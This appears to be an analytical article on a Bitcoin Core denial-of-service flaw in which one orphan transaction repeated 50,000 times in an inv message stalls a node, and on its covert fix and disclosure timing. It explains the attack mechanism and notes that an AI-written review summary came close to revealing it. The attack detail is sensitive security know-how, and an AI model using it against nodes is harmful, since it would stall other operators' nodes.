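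### CVE-2026-117348: one orphan, 50,000 times

Nodes announce transactions in inv ("inventory") messages, each listing up to 50,000 identifiers. The receiving node goes through the list and asks for any transactions it still needs.

Chowdhary explains that the affected versions did not skip repeated entries. If the same orphan (a transaction whose parents have not arrived yet) appeared in the list 50,000 times, the node ran the same resource-intensive checks each time.

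One such message could occupy the node for more than a dozen seconds, or about a quarter of a millisecond per entry. During that time, the node did not respond to any other peer, even one with a new block. It still applied Bitcoin's rules correctly when it eventually processed a block, and its wallet was not at risk. The developers had no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw.

The medium rating puts this stall between two earlier ones. The 2019 orphan attack, CVE-2024-52914, could freeze a node for hours, and the project uses it as an example of high severity. CVE-2025-46598, which the developers rated low, let an attacker send invalid transactions that each took a few seconds to check. The attacker could send them repeatedly without being disconnected, so the difference between low and medium was not large.

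Every 29.x release had the flaw, as did 30.x before 30.5 and 31.x before 31.3. Older release lines did not have it, although older versions are usually the more vulnerable ones. In the Karlsruhe count of 18 October, when no release yet contained the fix, 4,751 public nodes (56%) ran supported versions, and all of them were vulnerable. The other 3,671 ran unsupported versions and were safe from this attack.

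This made early publication less risky than usual, because many of the slowest upgraders were never exposed. Everyone who was exposed had installed a new major version or set up a new node since April 2025, so they are probably more likely than other users to act on an advisory.

### A security fix presented as tidying

Gregory Sanders, posting as instagibbs, opened the pull request with the fix on 4 August. Sanders wrote that there was no reason to process conflicting announcements, that the patch would avoid "spurious work", and that there should be "no change in observable behavior".

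The description was accurate for honest peers, which have no reason to name a transaction twice in one message, but Sanders left out how much spurious work an attacker could cause. It was still more truthful than Wuille's answer to a reviewer in 2024 that the code would be correct without the changes that fixed CVE-2024-52911.

Most of the public review concerned l0rinc's objection that one type of announcement could block another. A transaction has two identifiers. The txid leaves out the witness, the part that contains the signatures, and the wtxid includes it. Sanders agreed to have the node keep a separate list for each type of identifier. l0rinc had posted a test to support the objection, and later added an AI-written summary of the problem.

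The summary came very close to describing the vulnerability. If a node already held an orphan without a witness, it ignored an announcement that used the txid. An announcement that used the wtxid followed a different code path, where the node "treats the peer as if it had announced every missing parent". The node then had to handle each missing parent, and before the fix it repeated this for every repeated entry. This probably explains why the attack used so much of the node's resources.

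An AI model had publicly described the resource-intensive step in plain English hours before the fix was merged and fifteen weeks before the advisory. l0rinc had asked whether the patch could make a node lose a useful source for the missing parents, so the model did not describe an attack. Someone who asked the same model what would happen if a peer repeated the announcement 50,000 times might well have learned the rest of the attack.

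This partly supports Poinsot's view that LLMs make covert fixes easier to recognise. But a developer had already pointed the model at the right lines, and nobody in the discussion is known to have taken the next step.

On the afternoon of 6 August, after the merge, Poinsot, writing as darosior (2026), suggested in *net_proc* going back to a single list. Sanders wanted the change to also ignore a type of announcement that the protocol does not allow. Anthony Towns thought the spare list was harmless because its overhead was "near enough to 0". Poinsot closed the proposal less than four hours after opening it.

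The exchange hid the fix well because it looked like an ordinary disagreement about style. It was also safer than the 2024 discussion, in which a reviewer unknowingly argued for removing the protection, since every version the developers discussed in August would have kept it.

### 135 days from report to advisory

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Project Loupe reports the flaw | 0 |
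| 4 August | A developer known as stutxo reports it independently; Sanders opens the pull request | 27 |
| 6 August | The maintainer fanquake merges the fix | 29 |
| 22 October | The new disclosure policy takes effect | 106 |
| 27 October | 32.1 comes out with the fix; 29.x reaches its end of life | 111 |
| 16 and 17 November | Developers backport the fix to 31.x and 30.x | 131 and 132 |
| 20 November | 30.5 and 31.3 come out, with the advisory | 135 |

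The 27 days between the two reports are close to the one-month average that the previous section's model assumes for the easiest flaws. A single interval can't establish a rate, and stutxo reported the flaw instead of using it. But the old timetable would have relied on attackers not finding the flaw for more than a year, when an honest developer reported it less than four weeks after Loupe did.

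The second report arrived on the day Sanders opened the pull request. Sanders had evidently begun work before then, because the name of the patch's branch starts with "2026-07". The developers may have hurried because of the report, or the timing may be a coincidence. Conceivably, stutxo saw the patch and worked backwards from it, although 채 calls the report independent. If stutxo did work from the patch, they recognised a covert fix within a day.

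After the merge, another 106 days passed before the advisory. For the first 82, anyone could read the fix in the public code, but no release contained it. Operators could have protected themselves only by running unfinished software, and they had no reason to do so because they did not know about the flaw.

Under the 2024 rules, 32.1 would still have included the fix on 27 October, but the project would not have published the advisory until 31.x reached end of life in about mid-November 2027, sixteen months after Loupe's report. The new rule brought publication forward by about a year and gave operators on 30.x and 31.x a safe version, which the old rules did not guarantee.

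If the security team had rated the flaw low under the old rules, the project would have published it on 10 November 2026, ten days earlier than it did, while 30.x and 31.x were still vulnerable. Under those rules, a small difference in judgement about a stall of a dozen seconds would have moved the advisory by a year. With the label, the date depends on when the fixes are ready, not on the severity rating.

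### Why the October releases lacked the fix

The developers put the fixes for the three October flaws into 29.5, 30.4 and 31.2 but left out Sanders's patch, which had been in the newest code since 6 August. The patch was short and part of it was tests, so its size is unlikely to have been the reason.

The cover story may have discouraged the developers from backporting the fix, because backporting mere tidying to three old release lines would have looked odd. They also had no obligation to backport it until 22 October. But they did backport fixes for two other medium-severity flaws in the same releases.

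The release schedule is another possible explanation. The developers may have settled the contents of the October releases before they adopted the new rule, or before they decided that this flaw should carry the label. A late addition to a point release can require another round of testing, so it would then have been normal to leave the patch for the next releases.

An oversight seems less likely, because the stall's CVE number comes directly before those of the two memory-exhaustion flaws. This suggests that someone requested all three together, and that the developers had the stall on their list when they published the others.

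Operators on 30.x and 31.x received two security updates in just over three weeks. A payment company that needed three weeks to test 31.2 would have finished about when 31.3 replaced it. Publishing all four flaws together in late November would have spared the company a second round of testing, but it would have left everyone without an explanation of the memory exhaustions during those weeks.

The gap also gave attackers a small hint. In the release notes for 32.1, the developers had promised to later disclose the easily discoverable flaws that it fixed. They published three the next day, and many readers probably assumed there were no others. For 24 days after the release, a careful attacker could compare 32.1 with 31.2 and look for a fix that the older version lacked.

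Compared with some covert fixes from before the policy, Sanders's patch took a long time to reach a stable release line:

| Flaw | Severity | Fix merged | First release with the backport | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-52922, withheld blocks | Medium | 24 May 2023 | 25.1, on 19 October 2023 | 148 |
| CVE-2025-46597, crash on 32-bit computers | Low | 26 June 2025 | 29.1, on 4 September 2025 | 70 |
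| CVE-2025-54604 and CVE-2025-54605, full disks | Low | 9 July 2025 | 29.1, on 4 September 2025 | 57 |
| CVE-2026-117348, stalled nodes | Medium | 6 August 2026 | 30.5 and 31.3, on 20 November 2026 | 106 |

Operators on a stable line received fixes for the low-severity flaws of 2025 sooner, even though the developers had not promised to hurry with those. The comparison is a little unfair because the new policy did not exist for the first 77 of the 106 days. After adopting it, the developers took 29 days to publish the advisory, including three days from the last backport to the releases. That is still not very fast for a small patch that they had already reviewed and tested.

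### No fix for 29.x

The timing was worst for operators on 29.x. Those who read the October advisories and installed 29.5 had done everything the project asked. Twenty-three days later, they learned that 29.5 had another medium-severity flaw, which they could fix only by upgrading to a new major version.

The developers had promised to fix labelled flaws in every maintained version, and they technically kept this promise, because 29.x was no longer maintained when they published. But they had maintained it for 111 days after Loupe's report, 82 days after the merge and five days after adopting the policy. The case suggests that they fix the versions that are maintained when the releases are ready, not those maintained when someone reports a flaw. If so, a delay can reduce the number of versions they have to fix.

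Bitcoin Core's developers could have made an exception and released a final 29.6. In May 2026 they had made a partial exception for 28.x by adding the proper fix for CVE-2024-52911 to its source code seventeen days after its end of life. Another release would have taken more volunteer time and might have encouraged people to stay on an old line. It would also have helped a limited number of nodes. On 18 October, about 1,500 public nodes ran 29.x or 30.x, at most 18% of the total in the Karlsruhe count, and those on 30.x received the fix anyway.

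An operator on 29.x can upgrade directly to 32.1. Chowdhary adds that the patched releases need at least Linux kernel 3.17, macOS 14 or Windows 10 version 1903, so operators with older computers may also have to update their operating systems. Moving to 30.5 may require fewer changes to other software, but support for 30.x will end when 33.x comes out, probably in the spring of 2027. A business that chooses 30.5 may have to upgrade again within about six months.
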